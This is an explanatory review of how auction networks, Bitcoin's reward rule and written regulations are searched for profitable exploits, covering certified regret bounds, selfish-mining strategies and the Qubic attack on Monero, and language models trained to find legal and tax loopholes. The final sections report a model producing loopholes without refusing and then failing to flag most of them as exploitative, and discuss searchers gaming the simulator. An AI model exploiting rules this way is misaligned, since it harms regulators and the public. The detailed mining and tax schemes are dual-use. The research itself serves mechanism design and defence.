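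A layer of 128 units has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ on-off patterns, far too many to try separately, so an integer-programming solver handles them in groups. For each group, it calculates an upper limit on the gain from lying under any pattern in the group, and discards the group if that limit is below the best gain already found. When no groups remain, no lie can gain more than the best one found, so the result is a certificate.

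To make this work, Curry and colleagues had to simplify RegretNet by using piecewise linear functions, instead of smooth ones, to turn the network's outputs into probabilities and payments. Guaranteeing that no honest bidder overpays slowed the calculation, so in some networks they replaced the guarantee with a penalty during training. In those networks, about 5 percent of valuations led to a small overcharge.

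Gradient search found between 53 and 84 percent of the exact average regret. With one bidder and two items, the networks earned between 0.568 and 0.593. Theorists have shown that no auction in which honesty is always best can earn more than 0.55 in this case, so the excess must have come from violations of that condition.

The method is limited in auction size and coverage. Curry and colleagues went no further than three bidders and three items, where a calculation took 72 seconds on average. With two bidders and three items, it took 161 seconds. Each calculation also certifies the regret at only one set of valuations. They sampled up to 1,000 sets and found average regrets of around 0.01 with two items, but a few sets had regrets near 0.1. Sets they did not sample could have even higher regrets.

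*Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) attributes the limit on size to the integer program, which restricts both the network's design and its number of parameters. It proposes a bound on the largest regret during use. This bound works for virtually any auction network but holds only with high probability.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) removed the limit on coverage for single-item auctions. Myerson showed that an auction is strategyproof, meaning that honest bidding is best whatever the other bidders do, if a winner would still win after raising its bid and every winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The paper's solver searches all possible bids for a case where a winner would lose by bidding more. If it finds none, the auction is strategyproof. If it finds one, the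 researchers use the case for further training. If that fails, a repair step raises the winner's price to a level above which the winner's bid is certain to win.

The method needs very small networks, and the main experiments involved two to five bidders. With two bidders, its auctions earned on average 0.26 percent less than an upper limit on revenue, while a version of RegretNet that passed the same verification earned 2.7 percent less. With five bidders, the verified RegretNet earned less than a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price. Guo and colleagues conclude that violations had inflated the original RegretNet's revenue.

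Researchers have also certified upper bounds on auction revenue, in recent work mentioned in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026). A seller can use such a bound to judge how much more revenue another auction might earn, but not how much bidders could gain by lying.

### From a sample to a whole distribution

If a certificate covers one set of valuations at a time, a seller needs some way to generalise from the sets it has checked. Balcan and colleagues provide one for the average gain from lying. They take $N$ random samples of the other bidders' valuations and look for the combination of true valuation and lie that gains a bidder the most on average over the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average gain from any lie exceeds that figure by no more than

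$$2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of bidders, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and $d$ measures how intricately a bidder's payoff can vary with the other bids. With three bidders and a $d$ of 10, 10,000 samples leave a margin of about 0.28 at 95 percent confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 15 million samples. If the distribution is known, a computer can generate that many, but a seller who has to collect them from past auctions probably cannot.

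As in their first-price result, the bound requires independent valuations and honest rivals. The seller must also find the best lie on the sample, which a grid of bids can miss if the jumps in payoff are close together. For such cases, Balcan and colleagues propose adding lies to a list until every remaining lie earns nearly the same on the sample as one already listed. This works for any spacing of the jumps but may be hard to compute.

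They apply the method to auctions with explicit rules, not to neural networks. Dütting and colleagues proved a separate bound for neural networks, on the average gain of a bidder who picks the best lie for each set of valuations. The bound adds a statistical margin to the average gain on a sample. But gradient search may underestimate the gain on the sample, in which case the total is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Curry and colleagues suggest that their exact calculation could solve this problem, though only for auctions small enough for the solver.

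### Auctions in which no lie pays

A seller can avoid searching for profitable lies by choosing from a family of strategyproof auctions, in which bidders always do best by being honest. One reason to do so is fairness. Curry and colleagues cite Boston's school assignment system, which the city replaced with a strategyproof one after some parents learned to manipulate it and others did not.

One such family is the affine maximizer auctions. For every allocation $k$, meaning a complete list of who gets what, the auction calculates a score

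$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(k) + b_k,$$

where $v_i(k)$ is what bidder $i$ says the allocation is worth to it, $w_i$ is a fixed positive weight and $b_k$ is a fixed bonus. The allocation with the highest score wins. To find what bidder $i$ pays, the auction takes the highest score possible without that bidder, subtracts the part of the winning score that does not come from the bidder, and divides by $w_i$.

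The second-price auction is the case with one item, equal weights and no bonuses. A bonus of 0.5 for the allocation in which the seller keeps the item creates a minimum price of 0.5. A bidder who bids 0.8 against a rival's 0.3 then pays 0.5 instead of 0.3. If two bidders' values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, the bonus raises average revenue from about 0.333 to 0.417.

The payment rule makes honesty each bidder's best strategy. After paying, bidder $i$ is left with the winning allocation's score at its true values, minus an amount its bid cannot affect, all divided by $w_i$. The auction picks the allocation with the highest score at the reported values, so an honest report makes it pick the one that is best for the bidder. This is true for any positive weights and any bonuses, so a program can adjust them freely to raise revenue. If the program searches badly, the seller earns less,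 but bidders still have no reason to lie.

Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, trained affine maximizer auctions and let the program choose which allocations to offer, including lotteries. With three bidders and ten items, the best auction earned 5.345, which is 3.5 percent less than RegretNet's 5.541 but slightly more than the 5.31 from selling each item separately by Myerson's method. With five bidders, the trained auctions did not earn more than separate sales.

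The family of affine maximizers may also exclude the auction that earns the most. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every strategyproof mechanism is an affine maximizer if bidders can value outcomes in any way, including caring about who else gets an item. The theorem does not apply to ordinary auctions, where bidders care only about their own items and do not mind receiving more of them, so a strategyproof auction outside the family may earn more.

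*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) uses a broader family of auctions. Each bidder faces a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids, and receives the entry that ranks highest according to its own bid. A bidder can't change its own menu by lying, so an honest bidder always gets the entry it prefers. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that such menus can represent every strategyproof auction.

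Two bidders may choose the same item. GemNet's training penalises such conflicts, and a repair step then changes prices until none remain. The repair checks a grid of valuations and requires each bidder's best available menu entry to beat all others by a safety margin. The researchers limit how fast the network's outputs can vary, so the menus change only slowly between grid points. If the margin is large enough, no possible bid can produce a conflict, including bids that fall between grid points.

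The margin in the 2024 proof appears too small when bidders want several items. If the grid spacing is $\varepsilon$, a bidder's value for each item can differ by up to $\varepsilon/2$ from the nearest grid point. The proof allows a total error of $\varepsilon$ when comparing two menu entries, which is enough for two items. But with five items, rounding to the grid can change the difference in value between the full bundle and nothing by $2.5\varepsilon$. A wider margin would repair the proof but probably reduce revenue.

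The repair also requires a lot of computation. For two bidders and two items, it initially meant solving 10,000 optimisation problems averaging 9,771 seconds each, or about three years of computing. Shortcuts that use the trained network reduced this to about an hour. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, although Wang and colleagues report results for up to eight bidders and, separately, up to ten items.

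In five auctions with uniformly distributed values, GemNet earned between 1 and 12 percent more than the best affine maximizer. It earned between 0.2 and 5 percent less than the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer in four of them, and more in the fifth. The shortfall was largest with two bidders and five items, where GemNet earned 2.31 and the better unrestricted network earned 2.437. In the same setting, You and colleagues tested a RegretFormer that earned 2.46 and found a regret of 0.043, about 28 times the original estimate. Some of the revenue that GemNet appears to give up may therefore depend on bidders not finding profitable lies.

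### Partners and false identities

Like the proof for the second-price auction, these regret estimates and proofs cover only a bidder acting alone. They don't cover collusion or an agent that enters the auction under several names.

Suppose a seller offers two items in an affine maximizer auction with equal weights and no bonuses. One bidder wants only the pair and bids 10 for it. Two others each want a different single item and value it at 3. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder wins both items and pays 6. Neither small bidder gains by lying alone, because one that raised its bid to 10 would win but pay 7. But if both bid 10, they win and pay nothing. Each pays only for the loss its presence causes the others, which is zero because the partner's bid is already 10.

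Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom described this weakness in 2006. They also pointed out that a single bidder who wants both items can do the same by entering twice, without having to trust a partner or share the gain. Opening additional accounts may be easy for an AI agent.

The example cannot arise in GemNet's auctions because it requires a bidder who wants only the pair. In those auctions, either the values of separate items add up or each bidder wants just one item. But each bidder's menu still depends on the other bids. If a bid from a partner or a second account can lower the prices on that menu, the two can gain together. A tester could search for such joint lies by maximising the two bidders' combined payoff. A proof that the auction is strategyproof does not limit these joint gains, because it covers only lies by one bidder acting alone.

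Sometimes one owner legitimately controls several participants. Balcan and colleagues mention the American "incentive auction", which bought spectrum licences back from television broadcasters. Many owners held several stations and could gain by coordinating decisions across them, although some had praised the auction as obviously incentive compatible.

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara showed in 2004 that when bidders can bid on bundles and an honest bidder never loses money, no auction can both resist bidding under false names and always give the items to those who value them most.

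A seller could go further and set fixed prices that no bid affects. With one item and two bidders whose values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, the best fixed price earns about 0.385 on average, compared with 0.417 for the second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5. If several buyers want the item and the seller picks one at random, an agent with extra accounts is still more likely to get it. To prevent that, the seller would have to verify who owns each account.

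## Bitcoin's mining rewards

Researchers tested the auction networks on simulated bidders, but Bitcoin's reward rule already governed a currency worth about $1.5 billion when *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) described a way to profit by breaking it.

Bitcoin records transactions in a public chain of blocks, and anyone can compete to add the next block by solving a computational puzzle. The competitors, called miners, earn new bitcoins and transaction fees for each block they add. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that the chain grows by about one block every ten minutes.

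Sometimes two miners publish blocks that follow the same predecessor, which splits the chain into two branches. Under the protocol's rules, miners should extend the longest branch they know of, or the one they heard of first if the lengths are equal. Once one branch becomes longer, miners abandon the other, and those who mined its blocks earn nothing for them. Honest mining means following these rules and publishing every block immediately.

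If everyone is honest, a miner with 10 percent of the computing power earns about 10 percent of the rewards. According to Eyal and Sirer, people widely believed that no group with less than half of the power could earn more than its share. Miners formed pools only to steady their income, because a small miner working alone might wait years to mine a block.

In 2013 Kroll and colleagues proved that always extending the latest block is an equilibrium. But their model did not allow a miner to withhold a block, as Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) note in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*. People on a Bitcoin forum had already suggested that large miners might do this.

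### Withholding blocks

In selfish mining, a pool that finds a block keeps it secret and works on the next one, while everyone else continues to work on the old public chain.

If the pool also finds the next block, it has a lead of two. It keeps mining in secret until the others have almost caught up, and then publishes its whole branch. The pool's branch is longer, so all miners switch to it, and the blocks the others found in the meantime earn nothing.

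If honest miners find the next block first, the pool immediately publishes its hidden block, and the two branches are equally long. If the pool then finds the following block, it earns the rewards for both of its blocks. If an honest miner finds it and extends the pool's branch, the pool and the honest miners earn one block reward each. If an honest miner extends the other branch, the pool loses the reward for its block.

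The strategy wastes some of the pool's work and more of everyone else's. Let $\alpha$ be the pool's share of computing power, and let $\gamma$ be the share of honest miners who build on the pool's block in a tie. Eyal and Sirer calculate that the pool's share of the rewards is

$$R = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\bigl(4\alpha+\gamma(1-2\alpha)\bigr)-\alpha^3}{1-\alpha\bigl(1+(2-\alpha)\alpha\bigr)}.$$

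A pool with 30 percent of the power earns 27.3 percent of the rewards if $\gamma$ is 0, 32.7 percent if it is one half, and 38.1 percent if it is 1. Selfish mining beats honest mining when

$$\alpha > \frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma}.$$

The threshold is therefore one third if no honest miner builds on the pool's block in a tie, one quarter if half of them do, and zero if all of them do.

The pool publishes its hidden block only after hearing of a rival one. Eyal and Sirer argue that it could still reach other miners first by adding many computers to the network that do no mining, pass on the pool's block and ignore its rival. They also warn that above the threshold, each member earns more as the pool grows, which would attract more miners until the pool had a majority and controlled the currency. Some pools already had more than a quarter of the computing power.

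Selfish mining takes time to become profitable. If a pool has 40 percent of the mining power and a $\gamma$ of 0, its selfish mining at first wastes so many blocks that the chain grows at 70 percent of its normal speed. The pool earns 0.34 blocks every ten minutes, less than the 0.40 it would earn honestly. Lee and Kim (2025) point out in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* that Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks. That normally takes two weeks, but here it would take about 20 days. The difficulty then falls, the pool's income rises to 0.48 blocks every ten minutes, and the pool needs another two weeks to recover what it lost.

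Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length. This would fix $\gamma$ at one half, and they said it would protect Bitcoin against selfish pools with less than a quarter of the mining power. But they had calculated only the pool size below which their own strategy is unprofitable, and a different strategy might be profitable for a smaller pool.

### Computing the best strategy

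Sapirshtein and colleagues looked for the best strategy a miner could use against honest rivals. They treated the problem much like a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The state records the lengths of the miner's secret branch and the public branch since they split, and whether a tie is possible or already under way. After each new block, the miner can give up its branch, publish enough blocks to overtake the public branch, publish enough to tie with it, or wait.

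A miner wants the largest share of the rewards, but standard methods maximise a total. The solution was to guess a share $\rho$, then add $1-\rho$ to the attacker's score for each of its own blocks that enters the chain and subtract $\rho$ for each honest block that does. If the best strategy's score is positive, the attacker can earn a share above $\rho$, and if it is negative, the guess was too high. Repeatedly halving the range of possible shares brings the guess close to the true maximum.

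Branches can grow without limit, so the researchers cut them off, typically at 75 blocks, and solved two versions of the problem. One forces the attacker to give up at the cutoff, which gives a lower bound on its potential earnings. The other pays the attacker more at the cutoff than it could have gained by continuing, which gives an upper bound. The true optimum lies between the two, so the calculation produces both an exploit and a certified limit on what any strategy in the model could earn.

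The certificate also depends on the attacker having no useful actions besides those four. Sapirshtein and colleagues prove that publishing more blocks than necessary does not help, and argue less formally that returning to an abandoned branch does not help either.

The best strategies found earn only slightly more than Eyal and Sirer's. With one third of the power and a $\gamma$ of 0, the original strategy earns the same share as honest mining, and the best one found earns 33.7 percent of the rewards. With 47.5 percent of the power, the original earns 78.3 percent and the best one found earns 80.2 percent. The lower and upper bounds on what an optimal strategy can earn are very close for most pool sizes, but the gap widens as the attacker approaches half of the power, and at 47.5 percent the reported upper bound is 90.5 percent.

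Part of the improvement comes from sometimes continuing to mine on a secret branch that has fallen behind. A miner following the original strategy would abandon it.

This makes the proposed repair less effective than Eyal and Sirer thought. Under random tie-breaking, the threshold is 23.21 percent instead of 25 percent. Random tie-breaking gives an attacker that has fallen behind more reason to keep trying, because it can catch up and force a tie even if it had no block ready when its rival published. The rule still limits a pool that could otherwise win every tie, but it helps a poorly connected one.

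Below the computed threshold, no strategy in the model beats honest mining. But the model assumes that each block reaches everyone before anyone finds another. When Sapirshtein and colleagues allowed for delays, the threshold fell to zero.

The reason is that delays cause accidental splits. Suppose an honest miner has nine blocks on its own branch when the other branch has ten. The rules require it to switch branches and lose all nine, but if it keeps mining on its own branch, it has some chance of saving them. When the split is long enough, that chance is worth more than the work it risks. Any miner, however small, can therefore gain by breaking the rules in this situation. The gain may be tiny, because long accidental splits should be extremely rare. Sapirshtein and colleagues did not calculate it.

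The model also includes only mining rewards. A miner can pay a merchant on the public chain and hide a conflicting transaction in its secret branch. If the secret branch replaces the public one after the merchant has delivered the goods, the miner gets its money back. Sapirshtein and colleagues note that a miner who profits from selfish mining can keep attempting this at no cost, and that a miner below the threshold might profit by combining the two attacks.

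### Learning to attack more complicated systems

The exact method becomes impractical when there are too many states, and it requires every other miner to follow a fixed strategy. With two selfish miners, neither can see the other's hidden blocks, and each may change its strategy in response to the other. *SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) instead used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays a simulated version of the protocol many times and learns to favour the actions that earn more.

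SquirRL was first tested on problems with known answers. With a $\gamma$ of one half, it learned to mine honestly when it had less than 25 percent of the computing power, and above that its revenue came within 1 percent of the optimum. It also recovered a known equilibrium between two pools that infiltrate each other with miners who hold back the blocks they find.

An error of 1 percent in a pool's revenue can be a much larger percentage of its gain from cheating. When $\gamma$ is one half, a pool with 30 percent of the mining power gains 2.7 percentage points from Eyal and Sirer's strategy, and 1 percent of its revenue is about an eighth of that gain. Close to the threshold, an error of this size could hide the whole gain.

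SquirRL then produced new results. When one miner used the strategy that is best against honest rivals, SquirRL learned a reply that earned more than copying that strategy, so it is not an equilibrium for several selfish miners to all use it. With three learning miners, none earned more than it would have by mining honestly. Hou and colleagues say this suggests, but does not prove, that selfish mining doesn't pay when at least three miners attempt it.

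That result calls for caution, because better training might still find a profitable strategy for three miners. The learning software performed poorly with its default settings, and the researchers had to train it for about two million simulated episodes and temporarily reward it for withholding blocks.

The simulation can also be wrong. In an early version, strategic miners always acted after the honest one. Two competing strategic miners could then earn less than the honest miner even when they copied its strategy, which should have been impossible. Hou and colleagues noticed the problem and changed the timing. A mistake with less obvious effects could have gone unnoticed.

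SquirRL also found an attack on a simplified version of Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget, a voting system then planned for the Ethereum blockchain. Voters put down deposits and vote for checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. They earn money if their checkpoint wins and lose some of their deposit if a competing checkpoint wins. An earlier proof had shown that honest voting is an equilibrium for anyone with less than a third of the votes.

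SquirRL's agent could mine as well as vote. It secretly mined two checkpoints in a row and published the first when an honest checkpoint appeared. It waited until the honest checkpoint had almost a third of the votes, then published the second. This made the agent's branch longer, so the remaining voters had to support it, and those who had already voted for the honest checkpoint paid a penalty. The attack raised the agent's share of the voting rewards by up to 30 percent. The original proof covered only voting, so it did not rule out this attack.

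### Thresholds under other assumptions

Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain*, collect thresholds from later studies that used reinforcement learning.

| Setting | Share of resources above which an attack pays |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin after three halvings of the rate of new coins | 20% |
| Bitcoin after four halvings | 17% |
| Bitcoin after five halvings | 12% |
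| Bitcoin when half of the miners are open to bribes | 21% |
| Bitcoin when three quarters of the miners are open to bribes | 19% |
| Proof of stake with a longest-chain rule | 24.198% |

Each Bitcoin halving reduces the new coins miners receive per block, so transaction fees become a larger part of their reward. Fees vary, and an occasional transaction with a very high fee gives miners more reason to compete for the block that contains it.

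In proof of stake, a participant's chance of adding the next block depends on how many coins it has committed rather than on its computing power. The survey describes the proof-of-stake threshold as lower than the one for selfish mining. It is lower than 25 percent, but not lower than the 23.21 percent that Sapirshtein and colleagues computed for random tie-breaking.

Like other search results, these learned thresholds do not rule out that a smaller attacker could profit. An exact calculation can settle that question, but only for its own model. The survey mentions a 2022 proof that honest mining is an equilibrium below 33 percent. That proof uses a different model from the ones that gave lower thresholds, so the results do not conflict.

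Recent work continues to broaden the models. *Bitcoin After Block Rewards* (2026) models a miner's decision as depending on fees, network delay and the extra money the miner can make by choosing which transactions enter a block. *Mean Field Analysis of Blockchain Systems* (2026) argues that earlier studies based on Markov decision processes mostly cover specific attacks or narrow parts of a blockchain's design. More than a decade after the original paper, *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) still starts from the result that honest mining is not an equilibrium.

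### Selfish mining in practice

If selfish mining is profitable, one would expect to see more of it. In 2019, Hou and colleagues mentioned the lack of observed cases, and in 2025, Lee and Kim wrote that researchers had rarely documented the practice on a large scale.

Some cases may have gone unnoticed. Eyal and Sirer point out that a pool can publish its blocks from different network addresses and change its behaviour slightly to avoid a known test. Li, Campajola and Tessone (2024) look for statistical traces of such cases in *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems*.

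The best-documented campaign took place in 2025, when the blockchain project Qubic directed its miners at Monero, a smaller currency that hides who receives each payment, and advertised this as a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks by combining data from Monero's network, observations by Monero's users and keys that Qubic later disclosed. They found that Qubic's share of blocks exceeded half in some hours but never over a whole day. It averaged 28.33 percent during ten periods of apparent selfish mining.

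Qubic made less money than it could have expected from honest mining. Over those periods and the gaps that followed them, 11,045 of its blocks entered the chain, 4.0 percent fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining. The 11,045 includes Qubic's benefit from the fall in Monero's difficulty during the gaps. Difficulty falls much more slowly in Bitcoin.

The loss is consistent with Eyal and Sirer's analysis. Qubic's blocks tended to reach other miners late, so $\gamma$ was close to zero and the threshold was about one third. For a pool with 28.33 percent of the mining power, their formula predicts 24.56 percent of the blocks in the chain, and Qubic got 25.75 percent.

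Poor execution also contributed. In five of the ten periods, Qubic's estimated share of the mining power was above one third, where selfish mining should pay even with a $\gamma$ of zero. Yet its share of the blocks in the chain exceeded its share of the power in only two of those five. In one of the other three, Qubic repeatedly mined two competing blocks on the same predecessor, which wasted its work. Lee and Kim suspect that Qubic failed to coordinate its miners. An AI agent running a pool might avoid such mistakes.

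Monero's users reconstructed Qubic's hidden blocks from its network traffic and published them early when they could. In response, Qubic encrypted its messages and later left transactions out of the data it shared with its miners. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early publication affected Qubic's rewards. The standard model assumes that honest miners never respond to an attack, so it includes none of these moves.

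Selfish mining is rare in Bitcoin, but this is therefore only weak evidence that the reward rule is safe. Although the strategy has been public since 2013, large pools may not have used it more because they lack the necessary computing power or network connections, or are unwilling to accept weeks of losses first. Eyal and Sirer also suggest that some miners may stay honest to protect the system that provides their income. These restraints depend on who the miners are and what else they own.

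An outside interest can lead a miner to attack even when the mining rewards alone give it no reason to, as happened when Qubic attacked Monero. Qubic sold the Monero it mined to support the price of its own token, and the campaign brought it publicity. The plan may have failed on those terms too, since Lee and Kim found no lasting effect on Monero's price, and Qubic's token ended the period 43.2 percent lower.

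## Regulations searched for loopholes by trained language models

A computer can calculate the best way to cheat Bitcoin's reward rule because the rule is a short piece of mathematics. Tax codes and procurement manuals are written in prose, and nobody can list all the strategies they leave open, so a tester who searches them usually cannot tell how much the search missed. To measure part of what a search misses, Liu and colleagues searched old versions of real regulations whose loopholes regulators later closed, and used the amendments as an answer key.

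The SocioHack benchmark contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers rebuilt 32 of them from real regulations, including American rules on insider trading, drug patents and bankruptcy, and left out the fixes that were later made to them. Another 20 are invented regulations with familiar loopholes planted in them, such as paying for a statistic that the recipients can inflate. The last 20 move the invented regulations into fantasy settings, such as a magical academy, where a language model cannot rely on what it has read about real institutions.

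### Sixty plans per regulation

The searcher is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized language model that anyone can download. In each round it reads the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of patches (amendments that block earlier exploits). It then writes six plans for earning a high score, without being told to look for loopholes.

A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scores the plans. It matches each plan to actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences from written rules hidden from the searcher, and adds up the points. In the airline ticket environment, for example, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving.

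A plan that breaks a patch earns no training reward. Any other plan earns

$$R = \eta + q,$$

where $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and ½ if it does not, and $q$ is its rank within the group, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then makes plans with above-average rewards more likely. Gemini turns each successful exploit into a new patch, so the searcher has to find another one. Ten rounds produce 60 plans.

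Liu and colleagues compared this with three other ways of generating 60 plans. One-pass sampling writes them all at once and ignores patches. Iterative prompting shows the model the growing list of patches but never retrains it. Population search starts from sampled plans, repeatedly combines two of them and alters the result, and keeps the highest-scoring plans. The table gives each method's recall, the percentage of known fixes for which it found the loophole.

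| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fantasy settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| One-pass sampling | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Population search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

The percentages for real regulations are consistent with an answer key of ten fixes per environment, or 320 in all. If so, reinforcement learning found 196 of the loopholes, one-pass sampling 172 and population search 171. Population search, which combines and alters plans, therefore did no better than one-pass sampling, which writes 60 separate ones. But this version of population search keeps only the highest-scoring plans, and one that also kept unusual plans might do better. A language-model judge also rated the plans from population search as less feasible than those from reinforcement learning, with averages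 of 1.9 and 2.8 on a four-point scale.

No method was best everywhere, as was also true of the searches of auction networks. Reinforcement learning came first only on the real regulations. One-pass sampling came first in the fantasy settings, second on the real regulations and last on the invented ones. The comparison counts plans rather than computing time, so it leaves out the extra computing needed to retrain a model.

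Some of the lead may come from memory, since Qwen had probably read about many of the real loopholes and the amendments. In the drug patent environment, the model trained with reinforcement learning first exploited repeated 30-month delays to generic drugs, which Congress restricted in 2003. It then exploited payments to keep generics off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013, and later practices that pending bills would restrict. Liu and colleagues take this order as a sign that a search can anticipate reforms, but a model that had read about the history of the debate might produce the same order. A designer testing a new mechanism has no such history to draw on.

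Two further results show how much the outcome depends on the searcher. In the environment on social media engagement, the best plan from iterative prompting scored 720, while reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as much. Liu and colleagues also trained models only on the real regulations and tested them on the other two sets. The best of these beat models trained directly on those sets by more than 15 percentage points. Picking the best version after testing overstates the result somewhat, but the rules were the same, so a better-prepared searcher could find many of the loopholes that direct training missed.

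### Loopholes missing from the answer key

Even the 61 percent is only recall of loopholes that regulators already knew about. If $K$ is the set of known loopholes, $L$ the set of all loopholes and $F$ the set that the search found, the benchmark measures

$$\frac{|F \cap K|}{|K|}, \quad\text{whereas the tester wants to know}\quad \frac{|F \cap L|}{|L|}.$$

The two would be equal if known and unknown loopholes were equally easy to find. They probably are not, because a loophole is usually added to $K$ after someone has found it and used it openly enough to provoke a response. Estimating how many loopholes remain unfound requires further assumptions about how the search relates to the loopholes.

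Recall also counts every loophole equally, whereas exploitability depends on the most profitable one. If a search finds nine loopholes worth $1,000 each and misses a tenth loophole worth $1 million, its recall is 90 percent, but its lower bound on exploitability is a thousandth of the true value.

About 13 percent of the distinct strategies that reinforcement learning found in the real regulations matched no known fix. Some may be new loopholes, and others may not work at all.

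Research on American tax law gives an example of a strategy missing from the known list. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 known schemes, most of them from the Internal Revenue Service's public register. They gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal of each scheme, and asked for a strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of the 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 7. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

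One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. An investment fund makes two opposite bets and closes the losing one while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. Other investors then put in money, and the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year. The taxpayer receives most of the loss and little of the gain. A thorough search of court decisions and IRS documents found no precedent. The prompt had given the model the facts and goal of a different, known scheme, so the register's answer for that case was incomplete. A benchmark like SocioHack would group the new strategy with the other unmatched ones, including those that fail.

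Telling real loopholes from false ones is expensive, because many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour and language models were poor substitutes in this study. The grades that OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 gave to the generated strategies correlated only weakly or moderately with an expert's (0.30 to 0.48). When Blair-Stanek and colleagues replaced one step of each known scheme to make it fail, the three models still judged between 12 and 20 of the 36 to be legally arguable. A tester therefore has to sort real loopholes from many false alarms. A taxpayer can be less careful, since a strategy that would lose in court can still save money if nobody audits it.

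Models did worse at finding a single hidden flaw. In *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers made small changes to existing statutes that looked harmless but broke something important. The best of six models from the first half of 2025 found 10 percent of the flaws, with a 95 percent margin of error of ±13.5 points. The models had no training on the task, and only the planted flaw counted as correct, so this result does not contradict SocioHack's higher figures.

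Sadler and Sherburn also describe a flaw in Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several sitting members turned out to be ineligible because foreign laws made them citizens of other countries. The discovery forced out the Deputy Prime Minister and disrupted government for about 18 months. A rule's long use without trouble is weak evidence that it is safe if nobody has traced how it interacts with other laws. A language model could check thousands of such interactions.

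### A hundred rounds of patches

A regulator who accepts that one search will miss some loopholes could keep searching and patching. Liu and colleagues extended this process from ten rounds to 100 in five of the environments built from real regulations.

| Rules | Round with the highest score | Loopholes found | Known fixes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 0 | 65 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 1 | 32 | 80% |
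| Drug patents | 12 | 64 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 36 | 12 | 30% |
| Federal procurement | 50 | 46 | 80% |

Scores mostly levelled off early, while the number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 rounds. The levelling off is partly good news, because it suggests that patches blocked the most profitable plans. However, in three of the five environments the best score came after round ten, where the main experiment stopped. Even with ten times the budget, a third of the known fixes remained unmatched on average.

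By the last round, no plan passed the benchmark's checks in four environments, and about one in six passed in the fifth. This gives a regulator only weak evidence that the rules are sound, because a round contains only six plans, all from one model that has spent 100 rounds adapting to one list of patches.

Many patches also blocked only the wording of a plan and left its mechanism intact. Suppose a rule pays hospitals for each patient they discharge, and some hospitals send patients home early and readmit them. If a patch forbids readmission within 30 days, these hospitals readmit patients on day 31. They lose the reason to do this only if the rule stops paying for discharges alone. In the drug patent and credit card environments, the searcher adapted in this way, and its later plans looked more compliant but worked much as before.

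Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed recall, probably because a loophole complies with the rules as written and so triggers few penalties.

Operators may not be able to rely on their users' AI models to decline to exploit a loophole. The model Liu and colleagues tested often refused when asked outright for a way to hack the system, but it almost never refused when asked for a high score, and it still produced loopholes. When asked afterwards to review the loopholes it had found, the model flagged only 37 percent as exploitative and tended to miss those that relied on procedural ambiguity or on interactions between institutions.

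Safety training can also distort a test. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) used only low-stakes scenarios, in part because a model trained to be careful about a topic such as medicine might behave differently in scenarios that involve it. A tester whose model avoids exploiting loopholes because of such training will underestimate what a user with a less cautious model could do.

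### How far to trust the simulation

Gemini simulates the outcomes, writes the patches and judges which plans match which historical fixes, so a single blind spot could affect all three steps. Liu and colleagues checked two of these steps against people. Pairs of annotators judged 100 matches and agreed on 83. A third person settled the rest, and Gemini's judgments matched the final human verdicts on 93 of the 100. In three of its errors, Gemini had counted a plan as a match when the plan merely did what the fix requires. Annotators also accepted about 90 percent of its translations of plans into actions.

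Broad plans may also inflate recall. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten historical fixes because it combined many known tricks in a single paragraph.

A searcher can also earn a high score by exploiting the simulator instead of the regulation. To test for this, the researchers showed the searcher's model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, close to chance. This is some evidence against such exploitation, but trial and error can train a model to write plans that a simulator scores highly without training it to recognise them.

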